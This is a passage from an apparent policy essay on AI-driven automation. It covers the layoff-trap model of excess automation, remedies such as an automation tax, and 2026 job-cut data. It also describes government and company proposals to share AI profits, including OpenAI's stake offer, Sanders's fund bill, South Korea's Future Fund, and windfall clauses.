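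Better AI can increase excess automation, meaning automation beyond what is in firms' joint interest. If AI produces more per task than a person did, a firm that automates can also take sales from its rivals. This gives each firm another reason to automate, but when all of them do, their market shares end up where they began. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. If AI only becomes cheaper, automation becomes more attractive both to each firm and to the firms as a group, so the excess stays the same as long as some automation is in their joint interest.

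### Why a tax on automation changes the decision

A universal basic income would give the ten firms' customers more to spend. If it adds 10 to each firm's sales, a firm gets the extra 10 whether or not it automates, and automating still leaves it 25 better off. The policy improves everyone's position without changing what any firm does. Higher profits might also attract new firms to the market, which would reduce each firm's share of the lost spending and encourage more automation. Payments that go only to displaced workers, such as wage insurance, are more useful because they replace some of that lost spending.

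A tax on profits fails for a similar reason. If the government takes half of all profits, the firm's gain from automating falls from 25 to 12.5, but it is still a gain.

Giving workers shares in the firms slightly reduces the incentive to automate, because some of the profit returns to the market as spending. Even if workers owned all the shares and spent half of that income at the ten firms, the model implies that each firm would act as if automating cost it about 9 in sales instead of 5, still far less than the 30 it would save. No firm would voluntarily give away shares for this purpose, because it would get back only 0.05 in sales for every 1 it gave away.

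The firms could instead agree to keep their workers. Seven of the ten would be enough to make this worthwhile for the group, because together they bear 35 of the 50 in lost sales. But each member would still gain 25 by breaking the agreement, and the others would find it hard to see how much work it had given to AI.

A tax on automation works because a firm pays it only if it automates. The tax should equal the damage the firm's automation does to its rivals, which is 45 in the example. Automating would then bring the firm 30 − 5 − 45, or −20, so it keeps its workers. If AI saved 60 instead, the firm would gain 10 after the tax and would automate, and the ten firms together would also gain 10. The tax therefore stops only the automation that costs the firms more than it saves them. The government could spend the revenue on retraining, and the tax could fall as more displaced workers found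 good jobs.

A subsidy of 45 for keeping the workers would change the firm's decision as much as this tax would, so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas go too far, even on their own assumptions, in calling the tax the only policy that fully corrects the problem. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, find the same damage to demand in a model of the whole economy, and favour employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour. These make workers cheaper to employ, which restrains inflation and supports workers' income, though the government has to fund them.

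The tax would also be hard to collect. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that officials could estimate automation from firms' payrolls and purchases. But a new company that never employed anyone has replaced no workers of its own, even if it takes customers from firms that do employ people. The only country to adopt the tax might also push automation abroad. A government that hesitates to slow AI development because of foreign rivals therefore has a similar reason to hesitate over this tax.

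### Would anything replace the lost sales?

The trap exists only if the spending lost with workers' wages isn't replaced. In the ten-firm example, it disappears once displaced workers recover 40 percent of their income, because the lost sales then fall to 30, the same as the saving. If they found better-paid work, each layoff would increase demand and firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that this will happen soon, because workers who lost their jobs in the past have suffered large and lasting falls in earnings. Displaced workers might also lose skills while out of work. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) adds this to the model and finds that the corrective tax stays the same if all firms are alike, but the total loss is larger if some automate more than others.

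Owners also spend money, but even if those in the example spent their entire saving of 30 at the ten firms, sales would still be down by 20. The 70 that the firm pays for AI is also income for someone, however. The economist Brian Albrecht makes this point in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026), a reply to a popular scenario in which AI causes an economic crisis. He argues that every dollar of output is a dollar of income for somebody, who spends it or saves it, and that savings pay for investment such as data centres. If so, the ten firms might lose customers while builders and chipmakers gain them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think that studying a single market makes the problem look smaller than it is, because laid-off workers also stop buying from other industries. But it could just as well make the problem look bigger, since spending that leaves one market may move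 to another.

Albrecht's accounting doesn't guarantee that everything owners save will be invested. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Alex Imas works through a case in which nobody invests owners' extra savings. Workers start with 60 percent of income and spend 90 percent of any extra dollar, while owners spend 20 percent. If AI cuts the workers' share to 5 percent, output falls by about 48 percent, even though the economy could produce much more than before. To prevent any fall, cheaper goods would have to roughly double the basic amount that people buy regardless of income, but in Imas's example that amount rises by only about 5 percent.

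Imas himself thinks an actual contraction is unlikely, because it would require labour's share of income to collapse and rich people to run out of things to want, and governments would probably step in first. He does expect weaker demand to slow growth. Fornaro and Wolf add that a central bank could turn such a slump into a boom by cutting interest rates, but early cuts would raise inflation, and later, rates might already be as low as they can go.

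Cheaper goods are the other possible remedy. Albrecht notes that cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and employed more tellers. Imas offers a counterexample: artificial light became about 40,000 times cheaper, but people didn't use 40,000 times as much of it. The layoff-trap model leaves out cases like Albrecht's because total spending in its market depends on incomes, not prices. In the model, lower prices make customers better off by letting them buy more for the same money, but don't bring firms more revenue. The model is therefore a better fit for products that people already have enough of than for products they would buy much more of at a lower price.

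The ten firms lose as a group only because AI costs 70 percent as much as the workers. At 30 percent, each firm would save 70 and lose 50 in sales, so the owners would be better off with every firm automated. The workers would be just as badly off as before. As AI becomes cheaper, the conflict becomes less among firms and more between owners and workers, and a government could not count on employers to support a remedy. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) finds that automation can raise or lower total consumption, depending on how well workers retrain and how widely people own the machines, and places the United States near the boundary between the two outcomes.

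### When a firm's choice depends on its rivals

A firm in the basic layoff trap would automate even if it were certain that none of its rivals would. Rivals affect its decision because they absorb nine tenths of the damage its automation causes.

*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) describes markets in which a firm does react when other employers automate. Firms can rent AI by the task and stop paying when orders stop, but they have to pay a team of people every month. The team earns more from each customer, for example by tailoring the product. Suppose a team costs 100 more than AI and earns 2 more per customer, so it is worth keeping if the firm has more than 50 customers. If other employers keep their staff, there is enough spending to give the firm 60 customers, and it keeps its team too. If they automate, the firm has only 40 customers and the team is no longer worth keeping.

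Both outcomes are stable, as in the coordination games between countries, and firms may automate simply because they expect others to. The layoff trap is the case where wages add too little to sales to change any firm's choice. Temporary support for employment could move firms in Banerjee and Wang's markets to the better outcome, and they would then stay there with less help. In the layoff trap, however, firms would go back to automating as soon as the government removed the tax.

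### Jobs and layoffs so far

American employment figures do not yet show wage losses as large as those in either model. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering millions of workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread displacement. But they found that the number of workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs. This gap had widened since they first reported it in August 2025, and they found no similar gap among more experienced workers.

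It is less certain that AI caused the gap. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) notes that economic shocks unrelated to AI may have hit exposed occupations, and that an earlier study by Chandar found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations in a household survey. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) finds slower wage growth in exposed jobs, but wages in those jobs were already growing more slowly between 2015 and 2019, before generative AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no overall effect on employment. It also cites a British study in which firms with high exposure to AI slowed their hiring, especially of junior staff. Most plausibly, some employers are hiring fewer beginners because of AI, but not enough to noticeably reduce consumer spending.

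American employers attributed more announced job cuts to AI in 2026 than in 2025, although they announced fewer cuts overall. In November 2026 they announced 75,321 cuts, 71 percent more than in October, according to *Challenger Report*, a monthly count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas (Blumenfeld, 2026). Employers gave AI as the reason for 28 percent of them. In the first 11 months of the year, AI accounted for 142,393 announced cuts, 160 percent more than in the same period of 2025, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN (2026). Announced cuts for all reasons fell by 41 percent, and unemployment was 4.1 percent in October.

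These figures count planned job cuts, and a few large companies can dominate them. Ohio-based Procter & Gamble said in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. Ohio employers announced 15,790 cuts that month, compared with 1,380 a year earlier, so this one plan probably explains much of the jump, and many of those workers will keep their jobs for years. Companies also report their own reasons for the cuts, and an executive may prefer to tell investors that AI has made staff unnecessary than to admit that sales are weak. On the other hand, the figures leave out firms that use AI instead of hiring new people, which seems to be how AI is affecting young workers.

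In Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Andy Challenger of the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas says that consumer goods makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, are now citing AI as a reason for layoffs. This spread could matter because the layoff trap should be worst in industries with many competing firms.

### What early adopters gain

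Software developers adopted AI early, so they provide the best evidence of what a firm gains by moving first. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, so that undetected AI use wouldn't distort the comparison.

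| Measure of output | Increase after adopting all three generations of AI tools |
|---|---|
| Sets of code changes ("commits") | 180 percent |
| Projects worked on | 50 percent |
| Software releases | 30 percent |

The gains shrink because people still have to review the code, combine it and decide what to release. Judging by releases, a firm would still need about 77 percent of its programmers to produce the same software, but a manager who saw coding activity almost triple might think 36 percent would be enough. Some staff cuts that look profitable at first may therefore turn out to be mistakes.

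Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose, but downloads and ratings suggest that people didn't spend more time or attention on new apps in total. This resembles the Red Queen effect, with developers producing more to compete for the same customers. It could also mean that the additional apps were poor or that users hadn't found them yet. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, where the gains could be larger.

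The benefits also depend on who uses the tools. Research by Daniotti and colleagues, described in Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, found that AI had raised programmers' output by 3.6 percent by the end of 2024, and that all the gain came from experienced programmers. Beginners used AI more but hardly benefited. Today's tools are much better, but a firm that saw this pattern would have a reason to hire fewer beginners even without considering its competitors.

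### Fear of rivals or ordinary cost-cutting?

None of these studies separates fear of rivals from the wish to save money. When the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, its head, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. He may have wanted to act before they did, or he may have thought that any company could make the same savings. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a study by Li and colleagues as evidence that competitive pressure speeds up adoption, but they describe it as a study of firms that faced scrutiny over labour issues.

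One proposed test is to look for industries where profits fall during mass layoffs, since a technology that cuts costs should normally raise profits. Its proponents acknowledge that displacement hasn't yet been large or fast enough for this test. A positive result would show that automation had destroyed demand, but not what managers feared.

A better test would compare firms that could save the same amount by automating but whose competitors automated at different times. If a supermarket chain replaces its stockroom staff soon after a local rival does, while a similar chain with no such rival keeps its staff, the rival probably influenced the decision. The researcher would still have to rule out that the chain had merely learned from its rival that the technology worked. If firms are responding to rivals, persuading enough of them to hold back could protect jobs, but firms pursuing only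 their own savings will keep replacing workers until doing so becomes more expensive.

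## What governments have done about speed and disruption

Employers decide most job cuts, but only governments can tax automation or claim a share of AI profits for the public. If fear of coming second limits what governments do, they are likely to favour measures that don't slow AI development, especially in the United States and China, the countries most likely to build AGI first. South Korea and Britain have less chance of winning, so they have less reason to leave workers unprotected for the sake of the race.

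### Where Washington has sped up and where it has braked

The American government restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but it also earns money from the exceptions. Under a licensing rule published in January 2026, sellers of certain AI chips must give the government an estimated 15 to 20 percent of what Chinese customers pay, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*. This levy on part of the AI industry doesn't slow American developers, because chipmakers and their Chinese customers bear the cost.

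Trump has also tried to stop American states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, arguing that the United States was in a race with its adversaries and its companies had to be free to innovate. The order criticised a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms, including in hiring. It therefore used the race to oppose a rule that protects workers, though not from losing their jobs to AI. The July vote shows that the race argument had failed to persuade senators.

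In 2026 the Trump administration slowed down some American AI companies. It kept export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models until the end of June and asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a few approved partners, according to *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026). So the government will accept some delay when it is worried about security. It has not asked developers to wait while workers retrain, and the race alone can't explain why it treats security and retraining differently. But keeping a powerful model away from foreigners can protect a lead as well as slow its developer down, so the controls don't prove that the administration had stopped worrying about China.

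In September the leading companies signed a voluntary agreement with Trump on internal controls, outside audits and security, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. The administration's most prominent idea for dealing with the economic effects of AI has been that the public should own part of the companies.

### OpenAI's public wealth fund

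The idea gained attention in April 2026, when OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), its proposals for an economy with superintelligence. The fund would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people who own no shares. Policymakers and AI companies would decide together how to provide its starting capital. Thubron's *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* quotes OpenAI as saying that the fund could invest in both AI developers and the broader set of firms that adopt AI.

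The firms that use AI could matter more than the firms that develop it. If competition forces down the price of AI, the developers may earn little, and most of the gains will go to the firms that use it or to their customers. A fund that owned shares only in developers would miss these gains.

OpenAI's other ideas include taxes on robots, safety nets that start automatically and a four-day week, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reports that OpenAI also proposes faster development of the electricity grid. OpenAI needs that electricity for its data centres, so its paper combines compensation for the public with a measure that would speed up the company's own work. The proposals don't commit OpenAI to anything, and it describes them as "intentionally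 early and exploratory". It has offered research grants of up to $100,000 to people who develop them further.

### The five percent offer

On 5 June Trump told reporters that AI companies might give "pieces" of themselves to the American public, which would become their partner. Deutscher (2026), in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*, reports that he also said he and Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, "aren't that far apart" on economics in some respects. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* reports that officials had discussed putting the shares into Trump Accounts, the government's new investment accounts for children, or into a sovereign wealth fund, which is an investment fund run by a national government.

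OpenAI's Sam Altman had been suggesting something similar to officials since 2025. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving up 5 percent of its shares if other leading American developers did the same. Ziady calculates that the stake would have been worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion. The shares would go into a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests that state's oil wealth and funds an annual dividend for residents.

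Although $42.6 billion is a lot of money for a company to give away, it comes to only $125 for each of about 340 million Americans. If the fund paid out 5 percent of its value every year, each person would receive about $6 a year, or about $10 at the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI was reportedly seeking in the autumn. American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to the British magazine Prospect, and the $6 payments would add up to less than 0.02 percent of that.

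The offer would also do little to slow OpenAI in the race, because giving away shares doesn't use cash that the company could spend on chips, although its existing shareholders would own less of it. Nolan (2026) observes in *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* that a small donation before the company sells shares to the public would be a relatively cheap way to buy political goodwill. Investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026). Altman may sincerely want to share the wealth and also hope that sharing it will make the public more willing to let him continue. Whatever his motives, the offer fits the prediction that a company in a race will prefer forms of sharing that don't slow it down.

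### Half the shares and a vote

Sanders wants the public to own ten times as much and to have a say in what the companies do. His bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the shares of companies with at least $200 million a year in AI sales, payable in shares rather than cash. The tax would cover data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics as well as AI services. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI business within 90 days, so that the public would receive half of the AI business only. A company that reached the threshold later would pay the tax then. One that moved abroad would still owe it if it kept its management in the United States or had mostly the same shareholders.

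A seven-member commission would manage the shares. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. They would have to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and the fund's financial health. With exactly half of the votes, they could block any decision that needed a majority of shareholders, but couldn't pass one alone.

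This part of the bill is designed to provide a way to slow AI down, which Sen. Bernie Sanders says Americans must have (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). He also told reporters that the commissioners could try to stop decisions that might cause widespread job losses, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

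If half of the shares are worth an estimated $7 trillion, the AI businesses concerned are worth $14 trillion in total. OpenAI's $852 billion valuation is about 6 percent of that, so most of the fund's value would have to come from companies such as chipmakers and cloud providers. The fund would pay out 5 percent of its value each year, or $350 billion, just over $1,000 per person. If the same companies gave up 5 percent of their shares instead of 50, the payment would be about $100 per person.

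The bill doesn't allow the fund to sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. Private investors would own the other half of the shares and receive the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year to provide $350 billion for the public. That is more than all the AI investment expected in the United States in 2026, which the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) puts at close to $600 billion. Handing over the shares wouldn't use any of the companies' cash, but paying the full dividend would take cash they could otherwise spend on chips. Sanders acknowledges that many AI companies don't yet make a profit.

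His office also says that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but a fall in their value would still shrink the fund and the payments to citizens.

| | OpenAI's reported offer | Sanders's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each company | 5 percent, voluntary | 50 percent, compulsory |
| Estimated value | $42.6 billion from OpenAI alone | $7 trillion from all companies |
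| Payment per person at 5 percent a year | About $6 | About $1,000 |
| Public control | Not settled | Votes and board seats |
| Main legal obstacle | Probably needs an act of Congress | Needs an act of Congress and might be unconstitutional |

### Why the plans have stalled

The two plans face different legal problems. The government used an existing law, the CHIPS Act, to take its stake in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, but no such law covers AI developers. Sanders's bill would create one, but the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, notes that companies or their shareholders might then challenge it in court as unconstitutional. Roll Call considered the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses approve it by then.

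Critics mostly object to the conflict of interest. As a shareholder, the government would lose money if it delayed the release of an OpenAI model. Prospect compares this with Norway, which owns a huge fund built on petroleum and still issues new oil and gas licences in the Arctic. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* warns that a government that owned part of an AI company would also be tempted to rescue it with taxpayers' money. The Sanders bill forbids the fund from doing this, but Congress could still pay for a rescue from other sources.

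The conflict of interest could also intensify the race. If American households received dividends only from American developers, they would lose income when a Chinese company overtook those developers, and politicians would have another reason to prevent it. Public ownership would then widen the prize gap. This effect would be smaller if the fund also owned foreign AI companies or ordinary firms that used AI.

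The critics seldom argue that public ownership would help China, and the Congressional Research Service mentions international competitiveness as only one of several considerations for Congress. Fear of coming second may influence legislators in private, but the constitution, dislike of government ownership and distrust of OpenAI would be enough to explain why neither plan has succeeded.

The Trump administration has used rivalry with other countries to justify owning companies. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports that the government acquired the stakes without congressional approval, according to an analyst at the free-market Cato Institute. Many are in industries that matter for national security, such as chips and critical minerals. Trump, who had called Nvidia's chief executive essential to America's lead in AI, said in late November that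 he had considered a stake in that company too. The race can therefore increase public ownership, but the administration's purpose has been to strengthen American industry, and it has not set up a dividend for displaced workers.

When TIME asked Trump in the autumn whether he would take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might." He had rejected a slowdown in September because of China. He has thus left open the possibility of sharing profits while ruling out a measure that would slow development, as the hypothesis predicts. But his fondness for owning companies and dislike of regulating them could also explain both statements.

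### Amodei's case for taxes

Anthropic had not discussed a government stake with the administration, according to a person who spoke to Reuters in July. In a June essay, *Policy on the AI exponential*, Amodei had proposed other ways of sharing the gains. Roll Call quotes his argument that fast growth should create the tax base for shared prosperity. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, he writes, many people will probably need long-term income support, such as a universal basic income. Governments could fund this by taxing the relevant companies or raising capital gains tax.

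A tax on AI companies would take money they could have invested. A higher capital gains tax would spread the cost over investors in every industry, so it would put AI developers at less of a disadvantage against foreign rivals. The government would also have no shares of its own to protect, though if it depended on the revenue, it would still have some reason to want AI companies to do well.

Amodei also suggests universal capital accounts, which would give people investments of their own. Axios reports that Anthropic would give priority to people in jobs exposed to AI. That would direct more help to those who need it, but officials would have to decide whose job was exposed before they knew who would lose work.

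His case for permanent income support depends on displacement turning out to be large and lasting. By waiting, governments avoid building an expensive system for a problem that may never arise. But if it does arise, they will have to pass new taxes while many people are already out of work, and the companies they want to tax may be richer and more influential than they are now.

### South Korea shares a windfall it already has

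South Korea has done more than the United States to turn AI profits into public money, and it has also spent heavily to speed up AI development. The country's financial regulator cited global competition in high technology when it announced a 150 trillion won fund (Financial Services Commission, *Government Plans to Set Up National Growth Fund Worth KRW150 Trillion*, 2025). President Lee Jae Myung then more than tripled AI spending to 10.1 trillion won for 2026 (China Daily, 2025). In his budget speech, he promised that all citizens would share in the benefits of growth (The Asia Business Daily, *Emphasizing Korea’s First Budget to Usher in the AI Era*).

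Analysts expect Samsung and SK hynix, which make memory chips for AI data centres around the world, to pay more than 100 trillion won in corporate tax in 2027. All Korean companies together paid 84.6 trillion won in 2025, according to The Dong-Ilbo's *Presidential office floats nationwide AI dividend* (2026). In May 2026 Kim Yong-beom, the South Korean president's policy chief, proposed returning some of the extra revenue to the public as a "citizen dividend". He argued that the companies' success rested on foundations that the whole country had built over half a century.

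Investors reacted badly, and the Korean stock market lost more than $300 billion in about the length of a football match before recovering (El Financiero, *¿Corea del Sur creará su ‘Pensión del Bienestar?*, 2026). Kim Yong-beom said he wasn't proposing a new tax on profits, and the president's office called the idea his personal opinion. Here the pressure against sharing came from the stock market, and governments with no foreign rival could face it too, since shareholders dislike higher taxes in any industry.

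In July the government announced a less controversial plan. The president's chief of staff said a new fund would finance three large projects in semiconductors, robots and data centres while countries raced to lead in AI (Yi, 2026, *Government eyes new fund to invest tax windfall from AI-driven chip boom*). The same fund would also pay for measures against inequality and help people in their twenties and thirties with housing and jobs.

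South Korea's September budget proposal divided the Future Fund into about 53 trillion won for youth housing and regional growth and 109 trillion won in reserve (Financial News, *53 Trillion Won for Youth Housing and Regional Growth*, 2026). Parliament approved the fund on 2 December. The opposition had wanted to repay government debt instead, and secured a tighter limit on how much spending ministers could change without parliament's consent (The Korea Times, *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027*, 2026). With further tax receipts, the fund should start with 201.5 trillion won, or about $151 billion (The Korea Herald, *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr*, 2026). Unlike OpenAI's public wealth fund, it uses taxes that companies already owe, so nobody has to give up shares.

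Households have not yet benefited much. *Chip boom, shrinking incomes* (Kim, 2026) reports that their incomes fell by 2.1 percent after inflation in the third quarter, and the ruling party's leader has proposed a cash payment called the K-Bonus. A fifth of the Future Fund's planned spending for 2027 would provide about 150,000 won ($114) per person. But a fiscal researcher explained that ministers may move that fifth only between existing programmes, so the payment would need a supplementary budget. The opposition called the K-Bonus an attempt to buy votes and warned that it would raise prices while the central bank was increasing interest rates to contain them.

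South Korea may find sharing easier because its chipmakers supply several of the competitors and can earn money whether an American company or a rival reaches AGI first. The difference between winning and losing the race is therefore smaller for South Korea than for the United States. The Korean government also had unexpected revenue to spend, which makes sharing easier.

### Robots at Hyundai

Korean workers have received less support in keeping their jobs. In January 2026 Hyundai Motor's union opposed a plan to put humanoid robots on assembly lines. It warned that automation would upset the balance between production and consumption across the economy, an argument close to the layoff-trap model. Lee replied that nobody could stop a "massive wagon" once it was rolling, and compared the union's resistance to workers breaking machines when steam engines arrived, according to The Korea Times'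 *Lee calls on workers to swiftly adapt to 'unavoidable' AI robotics era* (2026). He wanted people to learn new skills. The Asia Business Daily's *To Hyundai Motor Union Opposing Robots* reported that he also suggested discussing a "basic society" as a response to inequality.

Replacing workers with robots could save companies a lot of money. Analysts cited in People Matters' *South Korea pushes AI job protection bill following Hyundai’s humanoid robot plans* estimate that maintaining a robot costs 14 million won a year, while a worker costs about 130 million. This excludes the price of the robot, but a robot can also work almost around the clock. A few extra months of negotiation would do little to change the long-term incentive to replace workers.

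Eleven opposition legislators introduced a bill requiring the national AI strategy to address job security and help workers move into new roles. The bill wouldn't stop companies from replacing workers. In July, the union began a partial strike, demanding that no robot enter the production line without workers' consent. The strike halted some production, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot* (2026).

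Parliament's 2027 budget also includes 2.9 trillion won for three programmes covering jobs, consumer finance and housing, according to *2027 budget of KRW 825T approved, targets help in everyday living*. South Korea has therefore offered money and training while declining to slow automation. One would expect this of a government that wanted to keep up in AI, but Lee reportedly argued that automation is unavoidable, which would be a reason to give the same advice even if no other country were competing.

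### China makes dismissal more expensive

The Chinese state has owned parts of AI companies for more than a decade through government-backed investment funds. The Congressional Research Service cites a study which found that the government had invested first in 71 percent of firms that received money from both government and private funds. Early state investment may have encouraged private investors to follow. State investment also often gives officials a say in the company's decisions, which is one of Sanders's aims. But the Chinese state has invested to develop the industry, and a government can own shares without paying the returns to households.

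China has also tried to protect jobs. The cabinet's AI+ plan of August 2025 promotes AI throughout the economy, but requires officials to assess the risks to employment and favour uses that create jobs. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authority publicised a case in which arbitrators ruled that a technology company had unlawfully dismissed a map-data worker after automating his job with AI. Chinese law allows an employer to end a contract when a major change in circumstances makes it impossible to carry out, but the arbitrators ruled that the company couldn't rely on this provision because it had chosen to adopt AI.

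The ruling gives employers reasons to retrain workers, offer them other jobs or negotiate compensation before letting them go, but it doesn't forbid automation. One case is limited evidence, though Chinese authorities publicise such cases to guide employers and later decisions. The ruling still counts against a simple version of the hypothesis, because China is one of the two main contestants and values rapid adoption. A plausible explanation is that its leaders fear unrest among the unemployed as well as American competition. The cost of the ruling also falls on firms that adopt AI, so it doesn't directly slow developers such as DeepSeek.

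### Britain buys some insurance

Britain launched a £500 million fund in 2026 to invest in domestic AI start-ups and make the country less dependent on foreign AI. The fund gives the public a stake in AI even though Britain doesn't expect to reach AGI first, and it reflects a fear of relying on whoever does. It is only about £7 per person, so even very successful investments would do little to replace lost wages. The government has concentrated on training to help workers, and in January 2026 it expanded a programme to teach AI skills to 10 million people by 2030. Training could protect some jobs and speed up adoption at the same time, so a government doesn't have to choose between them.

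### Other explanations for the same choices

Governments might have made most of these choices even without a race. Legislators rarely pass expensive measures against unemployment that hasn't happened, so we can infer little about whether they fear China from the lack of a tax on automation.

The countries also differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of the race. South Korea has a sudden surplus of tax revenue, while the United States borrows to pay for its existing commitments. China's government can influence employers in ways that the US government can't. Even within the United States, the OpenAI and Sanders plans differ in size, compulsion and control as well as in their effect on speed. If Congress preferred the smaller plan, it might be because legislators were reluctant to take half of a company from its owners.

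Legislators' public statements don't reliably show their motives. Some who oppose all business taxes may talk about China, and others may talk about the constitution even if their main worry is China. It would be more informative to compare their votes on retraining, which doesn't slow developers, with their votes on a tax on AI companies, which might. If support for the tax fell whenever Chinese models came closer to the frontier, while support for retraining held steady, the most likely reason would be fear of coming second.

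## Models of sharing the prize between competitors

Most governments have put off deciding who should receive the profits from AGI. Competitors could agree on how to share them now, while nobody knows who will win. If the winner had to give away much of its profits, or hand part of them to the loser, the gap between winning and losing would shrink and each competitor would have less reason to race. The best-known proposal of this kind is the windfall clause, although its inventors cared more about fairness than about slowing competitors down.

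### How a windfall clause works

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed that AI companies sign a binding contract to donate part of their profits if those profits become enormous compared with the world's total output. Their illustrative schedule works like income tax, with each rate applying only to profits within its band.

| Annual profits as a percentage of world output | Share of the profits in this band that the company donates |
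|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 | 0 percent |
| 0.1 to 1 | 1 percent |
| 1 to 10 | 20 percent |
| Above 10 | 50 percent |

Suppose a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It donates nothing from the first $268 billion, 1 percent of the next $2.41 trillion and 20 percent of the remaining $2.32 trillion. That comes to $488 billion, or just under 10 percent of its profits. The 1 percent band is meant to get a company used to paying before the sums are large, which would also make it harder to argue later that it never meant to be bound. In 2018 Apple, then the most profitable technology company, earned about 0.06 percent of world output and would have owed nothing.

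A separate body would distribute the money, by default across the whole world, and rival companies would have no special claim on it. The body might pay people cash or fund health programmes. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the public could elect some of its managers.

A company might sign because the promise costs little while success is unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a firm in 2019 with a 1 percent chance of earning that $5 trillion in 2060 and every year afterwards. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the promise costs the firm about $650 million, roughly 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. In return, the company gets immediate goodwill, finds it easier to recruit researchers who value such promises, and may be less likely to face punitive taxes or nationalisation. American directors could also defend the decision in court, because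 judges consider what a promise was likely to cost when the company made it.

The cost of signing rises as AGI gets closer. If the chance of success is 20 percent instead of 1 percent, and the profits start in 10 years instead of 41, the same calculation gives a cost of about $340 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that a company with a clear prospect of a windfall would be less willing to sign. Current share prices for the leading developers suggest that a windfall no longer looks remote, so the cheapest time to sign has probably passed.

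### Two rivals and a common pool

The numbers in this example are invented. Two rivals compete for a prize of 100, and each has an even chance of winning. Either can speed up at a cost of 15, which adds 20 percentage points to its chance. The extra chance is worth 20, more than it costs, so both speed up. Their efforts cancel out, and each can expect 50 − 15 = 35, instead of the 50 it could expect if neither had sped up.

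Now suppose they agree beforehand that the winner will put a share s of the prize into a pool, which they will split equally. The winner ends up with 100(1 − s) + 50s and the loser with 50s. Winning is therefore worth 100(1 − s) more than losing, and going faster gains a rival

20(1 − s)

The gain from going faster is less than its cost of 15 once s, the pooled share of the prize, is above 25 percent. With a pool of 28 percent, the winner gets 86 and the loser 14. Going faster would then bring in 14.4 and cost 15, so neither competitor does it, and each can again expect 50.

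Giving the pool to charity would also stop the race, because the donation would be the same whoever won. Each rival could then expect half of 72, or 36, plus whatever the donation was worth to it. Even a company that placed no value on the donation would do slightly better than the 35 it gets from racing. But O'Keefe and colleagues' schedule would not require large enough donations here, because a company whose profits stay below 10 percent of world output never donates more than about 18 percent of them.

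Sharing the prize could also lead countries to protect their workers. In the earlier game between two countries with prizes of 100 and 20, a country that left its workers unprotected gained 24 from better odds of winning but lost 15 from damage at home. If each country pooled a share s of its prize, the gain would fall to 24(1 − s). Once s was above 37.5 percent, the gain would be smaller than the damage, and both countries would protect their workers.

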